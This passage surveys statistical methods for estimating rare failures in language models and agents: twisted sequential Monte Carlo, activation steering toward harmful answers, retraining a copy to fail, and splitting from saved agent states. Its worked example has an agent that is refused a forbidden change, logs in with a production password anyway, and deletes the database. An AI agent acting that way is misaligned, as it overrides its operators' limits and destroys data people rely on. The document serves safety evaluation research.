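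If the new tokens come from a changed distribution, u also includes the importance-sampling correction. The estimate is the product of the average weights at the checkpoints, as in other forms of sequential Monte Carlo.

Suppose 1% of answers are hostile halfway through, 5% of those end in failure, and the other 99% of answers never fail. The failure probability is then 0.0005. A perfect twist gives each hostile answer 0.05 and each of the others 0. With 1,000 particles, about ten are hostile, so the average weight is about 0.0005. Resampling then replaces all 1,000 particles with copies of those ten. About 50 of the copies fail, each with a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, so the second average weight is about 1. The estimate is the product of the two averages, about 0.0005. Its relative error is about 35%, compared with about 140% for 1,000 direct samples. Most of the remaining error comes from variation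 in the number of hostile answers.

If the twist is badly wrong and assigns 0.5 to hostile answers and 0.001 to the others, the first average is about 0.006, which is 12 times the failure probability. After resampling, about 835 answers are hostile and about 42 of them fail. Each failure now has a weight of only 2, so the second average is about 0.083, and the product is again 0.0005. Each checkpoint divides out what the twist contributed at the previous one, so the choice of twist changes the variance of the weights but not the target. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) makes the same point about getting small models to write particular grammatical constructions.

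The twist must be positive for any text that can still fail, or the estimate will miss some failures. A very low value is allowed, but it can make the estimate too low in most runs, even though it is right on average. If one of the answers with a twist of 0.001 turned out to fail, it would have a final weight of 1,000 and raise the estimate to more than ten times the usual value.

The twist can also help to choose the tokens. Instead of drawing the next token v from p(v | s), the algorithm draws it in proportion to p(v | s)ψ(sv), where sv is the text with v added. The weight becomes

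u = Σᵥ p(v | s) ψ(sv) / ψ(s)

With the ideal twist, the sum equals the failure probability of s. Because ψ starts at 1, the weight at the first token is then the overall failure probability. Every later weight is 1, so a single sample would give the right answer. In practice, this requires a network that predicts the twist for every possible next token at once.

### Learning the twist takes failures

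Zhao and colleagues train the twist contrastively, raising its value on the beginnings of texts from the target distribution and lowering it on the beginnings of texts that the current twist favors. If the target is a yes-or-no failure, the texts from the target distribution are all failures, and Yang and colleagues object that finding them is itself a rare-event problem. A tester who has collected 100 failures by direct sampling has already measured the probability to within 10% and doesn't need a twist.

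A graded score lets the twist be trained before any text fails. For example, the training target could weight each story by a classifier's probability that it is toxic. The normalising constant would then be the mean toxicity probability rather than the fraction of stories that exceed the failure threshold. If every story had a toxicity probability of 0.001, the constant would be 0.001 even if no story exceeded the threshold. Estimating the fraction that do requires the yes-or-no definition of failure in the final weights.

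*Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* also finds that twists are hard to learn when the target is unlikely under the original model. Its method repeatedly refines the model on its own outputs so that the target becomes less rare. This helps produce such texts, but to estimate their probability under the original model, the weights would have to correct for every change to the model.

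### Levels as a curriculum

Splitting offers another way to deal with the shortage of failures. Zixuan Liu, Fangzheng Wu, Brian Summa and Zizhan Zheng proposed it in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (2026). As Xun and colleagues describe it, the method uses a classifier's score as a curriculum and trains the twist on samples with progressively higher scores. In outline, a curriculum of this kind works as follows:

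1. Generate complete texts with the original model and score them.
2. Set a level that about a tenth of the texts reach.
3. Train the twist, treating the texts above the level as the target.
4. Generate new texts with the help of the twist. More of them now have high scores, so set a higher level.
5. Repeat until the level reaches the failure threshold.
6. Run twisted sequential Monte Carlo with the final twist and fresh samples, and multiply the average weights.

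If each level needs 1,000 examples and a tenth of the texts reach it, estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ takes six levels and about 60,000 texts. Collecting 1,000 failures directly would take about a billion. The 60,000 figure is a best case because it assumes the twist learns each level perfectly.

The levels have a different role here than in ordinary adaptive splitting, which gets its estimate by multiplying the fractions of samples that pass each level. If the levels only train the twist and the estimate comes from a separate final run, adaptive levels or a poorly trained twist can make the estimate very noisy but can't bias it.

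The curriculum also depends on the score. It works if mildly toxic stories begin like very toxic ones; otherwise, each stage trains the twist to favor the wrong beginnings. The curriculum also can't start if every text that doesn't fail has the same score.

Two months later, the same four researchers and Gustavo Didier published the weighted ensemble method, which needs no training. On the rare toxic story described earlier, Liu and colleagues gave each method 14,336 samples, of which twisted sequential Monte Carlo used 10,240 for training and 4,096 for the estimate. At a failure probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, 10,240 ordinary stories have about a 12% chance of including at least one toxic story, so a twist trained only on failures would usually have had none to learn from.

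The efficiency gain of about 0.5 given earlier for twisted sequential Monte Carlo excludes the training samples. Including them lowers the gain to about 0.15. The lower figure is fair for someone who wants one estimate for one prompt, but less fair for someone who can reuse the twist many times.

### Steering the model toward harm

Angell and colleagues change the model instead of resampling its texts. They compute the difference between the model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless examples, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. The steered model produces harmful answers more often, and importance weights correct the estimate for the steering.

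Angell and colleagues use two techniques to keep these weights from varying too much. One mixes the steered model's next-token probabilities with the original's. If the original's share is α, no single ratio can exceed 1/α. The other samples only the first few tokens from the steered model and the rest from the original, so every ratio after the switch is exactly 1. In the earlier calculation, 200 ratios with a variance of 0.05 each gave a weight with a mean square of about 17,000. Switching after 20 tokens reduces that to 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7.

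They chose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point with the cross-entropy method. This method generates answers under many random settings, then picks the settings that give the most probability to the harmful answers, counting each answer in proportion to its importance weight. They tuned the settings on a tenth of the 313 harmful requests and used them for all 313.

The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues say 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. They found similar reductions when they measured how often models flatter users or make things up.

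The reference values came from 10,000 direct samples per request. If the probability of a harmful answer is 10⁻⁴, that gives one harmful answer on average and a relative error of 100%. Agreement with these values across many requests is still good evidence that the method works overall, but it is weak evidence that any one estimate near 10⁻⁴ is accurate, and no evidence of accuracy for much rarer failures.

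The same method did worse than direct sampling on the toxic story, perhaps partly because the tasks differ. A model's response to a harmful request often depends on whether it starts by complying or refusing, and the steering in the harmful-request experiment acted on refusal. After a compliant start, the original model may well continue with the harmful answer on its own. A children's story can turn toxic at any point and in many ways. Liu and colleagues also counted the preparation toward the budget for a single prompt, while Angell and colleagues spread it over 313.

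### Retraining the model to fail

Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to fail more often. It uses LoRA, a technique that adds a small set of trainable adjustments to a model's weights. For an importance-sampling estimate from N texts, they show that

relative variance = [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ] / N

where r is the fraction of the changed model's texts that fail, and χ² measures how much its mix of failures differs from the original model's. If half the texts fail and χ² is 1, the relative variance is 3/N, and 300 texts are enough for a 10% error however small the original probability was. The risk is that training makes one kind of failure very common and neglects the others. This raises both r and χ².

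The training needs a surrogate, a signal that rises as failure becomes more likely and can be improved by gradient descent. One round goes like this:

1. Generate 128 texts with the current version of the changed model.
2. Adjust its weights to increase the surrogate, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model's next-token probabilities.
3. Check how uneven the importance weights are. If they are too uneven, strengthen the penalty, and if they are more even than necessary, relax it.

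After 300 rounds, the method freezes the changed model and uses new texts for the estimate.

In most of the tests, failure meant that a particular token appeared in the text, and the surrogate was the average log-probability of that token. For GPT-2 texts of 50 tokens and failure probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,100 texts after training, compared with 92 million for direct sampling. Including training, the method used about 950 times less computation. The saving stayed above 800-fold for texts of 10, 30 and 50 tokens at every level of accuracy shown.

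The comparison above required only that 95% of the estimates be within a factor of ten of the true probability p, a looser standard than a 10% error. By the rule of three, direct sampling meets this standard with about 3/p samples. A single failure among them gives an estimate of p/3, which is within the allowed range.

The training takes about as much compute as generating 97,000 ordinary texts of 50 tokens, so it is worthwhile only for rare failures. Yang and colleagues also tested combinations of three tokens in ten-token texts, where the training takes about as much compute as generating 68,000 ordinary texts. The table shows four of these combinations.

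| Tokens that must appear | Probability | Gain after training | Gain including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and", in order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 12 | 0.017 |
| "a", "the", "king", in order | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 388 | 1.4 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,090 | 35 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 196 | 11 |

The break-even point is around 4 × 10⁻⁵. Allowing any order makes the problem harder because the changed model must cover every ordering, and neglecting one produces large weights.

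### An unusually helpful signal

Yang and colleagues chose these failures because they could calculate the true probabilities accurately. The probability that a token v appears in a text is

P(v appears) = E[ Σ_ℓ p(v | text before position ℓ) × 1{v has not appeared yet} ]

where the text comes from the original model. The model computes p(v | text so far) at every position anyway, so every text contributes to the estimate, even if v never appears. With this formula, the relative error was only 0.74% for the rarest GPT-2 failures.

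The formula makes the test trustworthy, but it also makes Iterative Unalignment unnecessary for estimating the probability of a single token. The method's estimates did not use the formula and counted only whether the token appeared. But its surrogate came from the same next-token probabilities, and few real failures have such a direct signal. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary step as the surrogate, such as the delete command when the failure is deleting data without permission. In preliminary experiments, the error grew as the surrogate matched the failure less closely.

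Yang and colleagues also tested a variant of twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which was only 0.87 times as efficient as direct sampling. This variant guides the texts by resampling particles and doesn't use gradients through the model's weights. It differs from the method of Zhao and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues left out of their comparison because training it requires failures. They left out Angell and colleagues' method for a similar reason.

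The 0.87 therefore doesn't show how well a twist would do if it were trained contrastively or with a curriculum. The surrogate in these tests rises before the token appears, so a curriculum could also have used it as a score. A fair comparison would give both methods this signal and the same budget, including training.

### Path sampling

Dorman and colleagues use Markov chain moves on whole texts and don't train anything. They also worked with a TinyStories model, and looked for stories with extreme values of two measures. One was the automated readability index, which rises with longer words and sentences, and the other was the probability the model gives to its own text.

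Their method samples texts from a tilted distribution, proportional to p(x)e^(λφ(x)), where φ(x) is the measure and λ controls how strongly the distribution favors high values. The moves are the ones described earlier, which give a text a new ending. If the cutting point is chosen uniformly and all the texts have the same length, the model's probabilities cancel in the Metropolis–Hastings rule, and the chance of accepting the new text y in place of x is

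min( 1, e^(λ(φ(y) − φ(x))) )

Each chain always accepts texts with a higher value and sometimes accepts texts with a lower one. Chains with different λ cover different parts of the range. Comparing the chains where they overlap gives the probability of each part, much like comparing neighbouring populations in the smooth-tilt method for vehicles.

In a 2026 conference presentation, Dorman and colleagues reported a 10⁸-fold improvement over direct sampling. Yang and colleagues object that the reference values came from direct sampling, so the estimates of very small probabilities have no independent confirmation. They also ran path sampling on their own token tests, with 1.38 times the computation that Iterative Unalignment used for training and 128 samples. Path sampling was accurate for moderately rare tokens, but it never produced target tokens with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

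That comparison used ample computation and had reliable reference values, but it tested a kind of failure that suits path sampling poorly. Each new ending can make a story slightly harder to read, so the chain can approach failure gradually. A token, however, is either in the text or not, and texts that contain it may have little in common with those the chain has already visited. Path sampling could therefore still work well for readability.

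### Why the headline figures can't be ranked

| Method | Preparation | Rarest failures checked | Reported gain | Basis of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered importance sampling | One steered model for all requests | About 10⁻⁴ | 10–20 | Samples needed to match direct sampling, without preparation |
| Iterative Unalignment | A retrained model for each failure | About 10⁻⁹ | Over 800 | Computation at the same error, with training |
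| Path sampling | None | About 10⁻⁵ | 10⁸ | Extreme scores, with no independent check of the tail |
| Weighted ensemble | None | About 10⁻⁵ | About 2 | Variance for the same number of samples |

Much of the difference comes from how rare the failures are. To meet the factor-of-ten standard, direct sampling needs 30,000 samples when the failure probability is 10⁻⁴ and 300 million when it is 10⁻⁸. A method that needs 500 samples in both cases would use 60 times fewer samples than direct sampling in the first and 600,000 times fewer in the second. A large gain on a very rare token therefore doesn't show that a method would beat weighted ensemble on a toxic story.

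### A benchmark with known answers

PosteriorBench, from Xun and colleagues, compares several of these methods on the same tasks. They used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, to generate 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts, then searched the billion responses for seven behaviors, such as profanity, switching to Chinese characters and repeating a word. Across the 21 tasks, the probability of the behavior ranges from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. Simple text searches define the behaviors, so the labels are exact.

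Each method has to build a sampler that shows the behavior at least 10% of the time. The benchmark then compares the sampler's examples of the behavior with the original model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities and is zero when they match. Forward KL is high when the sampler is unlikely to produce examples that the original model would, and reverse KL is high when the sampler produces examples that the original would almost never write.

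Xun and colleagues found no method that both used few model calls and stayed faithful to the original model. Prompting and steering stopped improving after about 100,000 calls. The simplest training method, which fine-tunes the model on real examples collected from the original model, matched them after about a million calls and kept improving. However, a sampler is supposed to avoid the computation needed to collect those examples. No training method from earlier work, including the contrastive twists of Zhao and colleagues, was more efficient than this baseline.

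One task asked what "get sandbagged" means, and the rare behavior was profanity, with a probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵.

| Sampler | Model calls to build it | Forward KL (capped at 50) | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on real examples | 3.7 million | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Best system prompt | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Steering | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

Importance sampling needs roughly e^KL examples, which is about 22 for a divergence of 3.1 and 80 billion for 25.1. The steered model's example was mostly scrambled letters and a swear word, which the original model would almost never write. Letting the original model finish the response, as Angell and colleagues do, reduced both divergences for every method that Xun and colleagues combined with it.

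The comparison is fair to methods that get only yes-or-no labels, and it counts the computation needed to build each sampler. It is less informative about twisted sequential Monte Carlo. The benchmark requires a sampler whose probability of producing any given response can be computed, which is hard when a population is resampled. It therefore uses the twist only to adjust next-token probabilities, without the resampling that can correct the twist's errors. Zhao and colleagues had also trained their twists with a graded signal, which the benchmark doesn't provide.

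The benchmark excludes Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, along with other methods, because they need continuous scores. This makes sense for a test of yes-or-no behaviors, but it leaves the curriculum untested on the tasks with the best reference data. Xun and colleagues have released all the responses and allow others to relabel them, so someone could add a graded score and compare the curriculum with fine-tuning using the same amount of compute.

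## Tool-using agents: branching from saved states

A language-model agent repeatedly writes an action, such as a command or a request to an outside service, and reads the result after a tool carries it out. To estimate how often such an agent does something disastrous, splitting would copy the runs that come closest to disaster and let each copy continue differently, as in the vehicle simulations. With plain text, saving the words written so far was enough. But an agent also changes files, starts programs and sends requests, so if we copied only its transcript, the copy would continue in an environment that doesn't match what the transcript describes.

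### What a snapshot has to contain

*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) tests customer-service agents against a simulated user and saves a snapshot before each of the user's turns. Each snapshot contains the conversation, the agent's internal state, the state of the tools and their data, the simulated user's context and the original random seed. A splitting algorithm would have to replace that seed with a new one.

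One can also rebuild a state by repeating the agent's actions. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that fix bugs in real software projects. They started a fresh container (an isolated environment with its own files) and reran the recorded commands. After each step, they compared the output and the changed files with the original, ignoring differences such as timestamps. The replay matched the original for 70 of 94 runs. They dropped the other 24, whose commands printed values that changed between executions. In a splitting estimate, dropping such runs could cause bias, because they may fail more or less often than the rest.

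Saving the state during the run avoids this problem. A container image stores files but not running programs, so an agent that has left something running in the background needs a snapshot of the whole virtual machine. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes a system that takes such snapshots for agents that operate a computer. When a run fails, the system rolls the machine back to an earlier step and the agent tries again, with feedback on what went wrong. The feedback is useful for collecting training data, but a splitting estimate needs copies that continue as the agent normally would, without feedback.

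A copy should also get only the steps its parent had remaining. Shen and colleagues limited runs to 100 steps, so a run resumed after step 60 got 40 more. A copy given 100 new steps would have more chances to fail or recover than any real run.

Outside services are the hardest part to save. A tester can't undo a real payment or return a live website to an earlier state. Recorded responses help only while a branch makes the same requests as its parent, and branches are meant to diverge. The tester therefore needs simulated services that can answer new requests, with a separate copy for each branch so that one can't delete a record another is about to read. Nakash and colleagues use simulated airline, retail and telecom services, while Shen and colleagues block all network access. These choices are part of the reference distribution, so the measured failure probability applies to the agent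 in that setting.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which copies the sandboxes of software-engineering agents to compare alternative actions, assumes the sandboxes are deterministic. Splitting doesn't need this assumption, so a search tool may return different results each time, as long as each copy gets its own random draw and the snapshot contains everything else that affects the results.

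### Levels for a destructive action

Suppose an agent is told to clear old records from a company's test database and not to touch the production database, which customers rely on. Failure means deleting the production database. Everything runs in a sandbox with fake data. The table shows a possible set of levels, with made-up probabilities.

| Level | What the agent has done | Probability of getting this far |
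|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the production server's settings | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | Read the production password | 10⁻² |
| 3 | Attempted a forbidden change and been refused | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | Logged in with the password after the refusal | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | Deleted the production database | 10⁻⁵ |

A run's score is the highest level it has reached so far. If the agent finds a way to delete the database without reading the password, the score goes straight to 5, and the run counts as having passed all the levels in between. All five levels can be read from the tool logs, so no judge has to interpret the agent's intentions.

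A finer score could also account for how serious each action is. *CASEL* (2026) sets the level of scrutiny for an agent's tool calls from estimates of how likely each is to be wrong, how bad the consequences would be and whether they can be reversed. A web search and a money transfer may each have a 20% chance of error, but the search is easy to repeat and the transfer may be permanent. Seriousness is only a rough guide for splitting, however, because an authorised transfer can be irreversible without bringing the run any closer to failure.

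*ProbGuard* (2026) estimates something closer to the committor, the chance that a partly written answer will end up unsafe. It approximates the true value by completing the answer many times. A similar estimate for agents could rank runs that have reached one level but not the next. But when failures are rare, repeated completions approximate the true value poorly, because usually none of them will fail.

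### What the estimate would cost

Estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 30% takes about 1/(10⁻⁵ × 0.3²), or 1.1 million, direct runs. With five levels that each have a conditional probability of 0.1, the relative variance under ideal conditions is 45/N, where N is the number of runs per level. A 30% error corresponds to a relative variance of 0.3² = 0.09, so N = 500.

The tester starts 500 runs and saves the state of each run that opens the production settings, at the moment it does so. About 50 runs get that far. The tester then starts 500 new runs, each from one of those 50 states chosen at random, and about 50 of them read the password. After five stages and 2,500 runs, about 50 runs have deleted the database. The tester estimates the probability that a run deletes the database by multiplying together the fraction of runs that reached the next step in each of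 the five stages.

Most of the 2,500 runs are partial. If the levels come at regular intervals, so that the second stage has four fifths of a run left to simulate, the third has three fifths, and so on, the total work equals about 1,500 full runs. Direct sampling would take about 740 times as much work.

*Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) considers resuming a network-repair agent from every turn of 30 recorded runs. This would take 114,520 resumed runs and about 6,000 GPU hours, or about three minutes per run. At this rate, 2,500 partial runs would take about 130 hours, and 1.1 million direct runs would take at least 58,000 hours.

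### Where the savings shrink

The ideal calculation assumes that all runs at a level are equally likely to reach the next one, which isn't true if the judge is noisy. Suppose the tester uses a language model to recognise forbidden attempts at level 3. It flags all 50 real attempts but also a fifth of the other 450 runs, which have no chance of going further. Only 50 of the 140 flagged runs are useful starting points, so about 18 runs reach level 4 instead of 50. This raises the relative error of the whole estimate from 30% to about 35%.

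Missed attempts are the worse error, because the algorithm discards those runs, which usually makes the estimate too low. A judge may also score the same transcript differently each time, so the tester should score each state once and save the score with the snapshot. Otherwise, a copy may score below the level its parent just passed.

Current judges can be much worse than the one in this example. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, tested guard models, which label content as safe or unsafe, on pairs of runs with identical messages and actions. Only the description of the tool that the agent called differed, and that difference made one run in each pair unsafe. The guards' outputs ranked these pairs no better than chance, although the models' internal activations ranked up to 94% of them correctly.

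Jiao and Anderson then trained a classifier on a model's internal activations. Across six benchmarks, it scored 86.2 out of 100 on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, compared with 62.3 for the best existing guard. On benchmarks left out of its training, its lead was smaller, at 65.7 to 61.1. All of these scores are for complete runs, and partial runs contain less evidence.

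Sudden failures reduce the savings even if the scores are perfect. Suppose one run in ten opens the production settings, and one in 10,000 of those then deletes the database with a single mistyped command. The failure probability is still 10⁻⁵, but there is nothing to detect between the two events. The last stage needs about 111,000 runs for a 30% error, so splitting uses only about ten times fewer runs than direct sampling. If the tester can see the model's next-token probabilities, the probability of the dangerous command might serve as a warning sign, as it did for single words in Yang and colleagues' experiments, but an agent can usually delete a database with many different commands.

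After the refusal at level 3, an agent might recover by apologising and going back to the test database. Each copy restarts from the moment of the refusal and can either back off or continue. If 97% of copies back off, the next conditional probability is at most 0.03 instead of 0.1, and the tester needs more runs or another level in between. Whether a deletion still counts as a failure if the agent later recovers the data depends on how the tester defines failure. If half of the agents that delete the database restore it from a backup, the probability of a deletion is 10⁻⁵ but the probability of permanent data loss is 5 × 10⁻⁶.

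Shared ancestry is a risk here too. With 50 survivors at each level, the 50 runs that delete the database descend from only about 16 of the original 500. An agent may form a mistaken plan in its first few steps, and every copy keeps that plan in its message history. If a few early plans account for most of the failures, repeating the procedure with 500 new starting runs could give a very different estimate.

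### Why branches must start from the agent's own runs

Reaching the later levels takes time, so a tester might prepare starting states for them by hand, for instance by writing a transcript in which the agent has already read the password. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used prepared states in 2024 to estimate how likely language models were to complete dangerous tasks. Their milestone method divides a task into steps that the agent must complete in order. It tests the agent on each step with the earlier steps already done, then multiplies the success rates.

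In one task with four milestones, two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues calculated from this that the probability of completing the task in one try was below one in 2,700, with 97.5% credibility. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a result implies for repeated attempts. The ten failures at each milestone support an upper limit of 1% on the risk that the agent completes the task within 185 attempts at individual milestones if every failure sends it back to the start, but within only ten attempts if it keeps its progress after a failure.

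Both figures assume that the agent is at least as likely to succeed from the prepared states as from the states it reaches itself, which the test doesn't check. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how a shared cause can break this assumption. Suppose an agent forms a plan at the start of each run, and 1% of plans succeed at every milestone while the rest fail at every milestone. If we test two milestones separately, with a new plan each time, we find a 1% success rate at each and estimate that the agent passes both in one run in 10,000. The true probability is 1%, because every run that passes the first milestone also passes the second.

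Branching gives the right answer here because the copies of successful runs keep the plan in their message history. It would give a wrong answer if the shared cause were outside the snapshot, for example if a provider used a slightly different version of the model on some days and the copies ran on a different day from their parents.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) compared the milestone method with direct measurements on ten tasks. The agents, which used GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo, had to use a terminal, run Python code and solve logic and maths problems. The researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each milestone 100 times. They generally started later milestones from randomly chosen runs that had passed the previous one, so their version is close to splitting with fixed levels.

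When a full run counted as a success only if it passed every milestone in order, the directly measured success rate was inside the method's 97.5% confidence interval for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer mattered, the measured rate was outside the interval for seven tasks, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low. The agents had found correct answers by other routes, which the product of milestone probabilities leaves out. A danger estimate could be too low for the same reason if it counted only deletions that followed the expected steps.

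The one task that didn't match under the stricter rule shows how much the starting state can matter. Only seven of 100 runs passed its first milestone, and their solutions were poor. Starting the second milestone from these solutions gave an estimate of 0.1% for the whole task, while starting it from a solution written by a person gave 4.3%. The direct measurement was 1%, but this was a single success in 100 runs, too few to tell which estimate was closer. The agent was about 40 times as likely to pass the second milestone from the human solution as from its own.

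Starting an agent from a prepared state could make dangerous actions look more or less likely than they are. For example, an agent that went looking for a password may be more likely to misuse it than one whose prepared transcript shows it finding the password by accident.

For milestones that the agent never passed, Phuong and colleagues used a method called expert best-of-N. The model generates several options for its next message, sorted from most to least probable, and an expert picks the first one that would make progress. If the expert picks the i-th option, the method multiplies the estimated probability of success by 1/(i(i + 1)).

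This factor is 1/2 even when the first suggestion is good and almost any other would have worked too. One of the ten test tasks only required the agent to double a number repeatedly over eight steps. The agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert method's estimate was 0.4%, which is 1/2⁸. Højmark and colleagues describe the method as importance sampling with the wrong weights. Across the ten tasks, the estimates were consistently too low and had little correlation with the true success rates.

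Højmark and colleagues suggested adapting rare-event methods such as weighted ensemble instead. Weighted ensemble could put agents that have backed off in a different bin from those still looking for a way around a refusal.

### What researchers had built by 2026

Shen and colleagues came close to measuring the committor for agents. Their "prefix value" is the probability that an agent will complete its task if it continues from a given step, so 1 minus this value is the probability that it will fail. They resumed each run at least eight times from points along its length, and more often where the chance of success seemed to drop. For one agent, this took 15,576 continuations of 47 failed runs, or about 331 per run. A splitting estimate with 2,500 partial runs would need about as many continuations as they used for eight failed runs.

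They also asked four language models to read the transcripts and mark the first mistake. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success didn't fall. Only seven of 188 answers identified the step with the largest drop. In an offline comparison, restarting runs at points chosen from the measured probabilities raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the steps the models marked didn't help. A judge's reading of a transcript may therefore be a poor score for splitting, even when the judge is a strong model.

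These were common failures, on tasks that the agent solved two to six times in eight attempts. Eight continuations are too few to estimate the probability of a rare failure. Even if none of them fails, the 95% upper bound is 31%. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* resumed the network-repair agent before and after 102 of its actions. The agent's estimated chance of success didn't change for 75 of them, including all 19 harmful ones, because the outcome was already nearly certain. Building a score simply by resuming runs from many states therefore takes a lot of compute, and it may not detect the actions that matter.

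Nakash and colleagues use snapshots to find more failures. Their method, DIVERT, uses a language model to choose a turn at which a different reply from the user might change what the agent does. DIVERT then generates three alternative replies, picks the one least like the original, and resumes the conversation from the snapshot. With 12 conversations per task, replacing four full conversations with branches raised the number of failures per 100,000 tokens from 13.6 to 16.2. The number of tasks with at least one failure rose from 78 to 81.

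DIVERT doesn't estimate how often these failures would happen, because it deliberately chooses unusual replies. If one real user in 1,000 would give a certain reply, but a third of the test conversations contain it, failures caused by that reply will be over 300 times too common in the test. A splitting version would draw replies from the simulated user's normal distribution and use how unusual they are only to decide which conversations to copy.

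*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) searches the tree of possible agent runs instead of sampling it. Its system, BOA, extends partial runs a few tokens at a time and uses a language-model judge to prioritise those most likely to become unsafe. In tests of four models on 72 prompts, with ten minutes allowed per prompt, BOA found unsafe runs that ordinary tests had missed.

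BOA defines its "safety score" as the share of probability that falls on safe runs, among runs above a chosen likelihood threshold. In the experiments, however, the score is the fraction of explored runs that the judge labels safe. Because the search targets unsafe runs, this fraction doesn't measure how often the agent fails in normal use. The score can also miss a failure that can happen in many slightly different ways, each with a likelihood below the threshold.

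As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full splitting estimate of a rare failure in a tool-using language-model agent. Yang and colleagues present their method as a step toward measuring agent risks, but they tested it on generated text. Liu and colleagues also used generated text to test weighted ensemble, and Eshra and colleagues applied subset simulation to prompts. The closest experiment on agents is probably Højmark and colleagues' test of their version of the milestone method. They continued the agents' own runs, but they measured success on tasks that the agents completed at least 1% of the time.

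A first test could use a failure common enough to measure directly. Estimating a probability of 10⁻³ with a 30% error takes about 11,000 direct runs, while splitting with three levels would ideally take about 900 partial runs. The combined total is less than the 15,576 continuations that Shen and colleagues ran for one of their agents.
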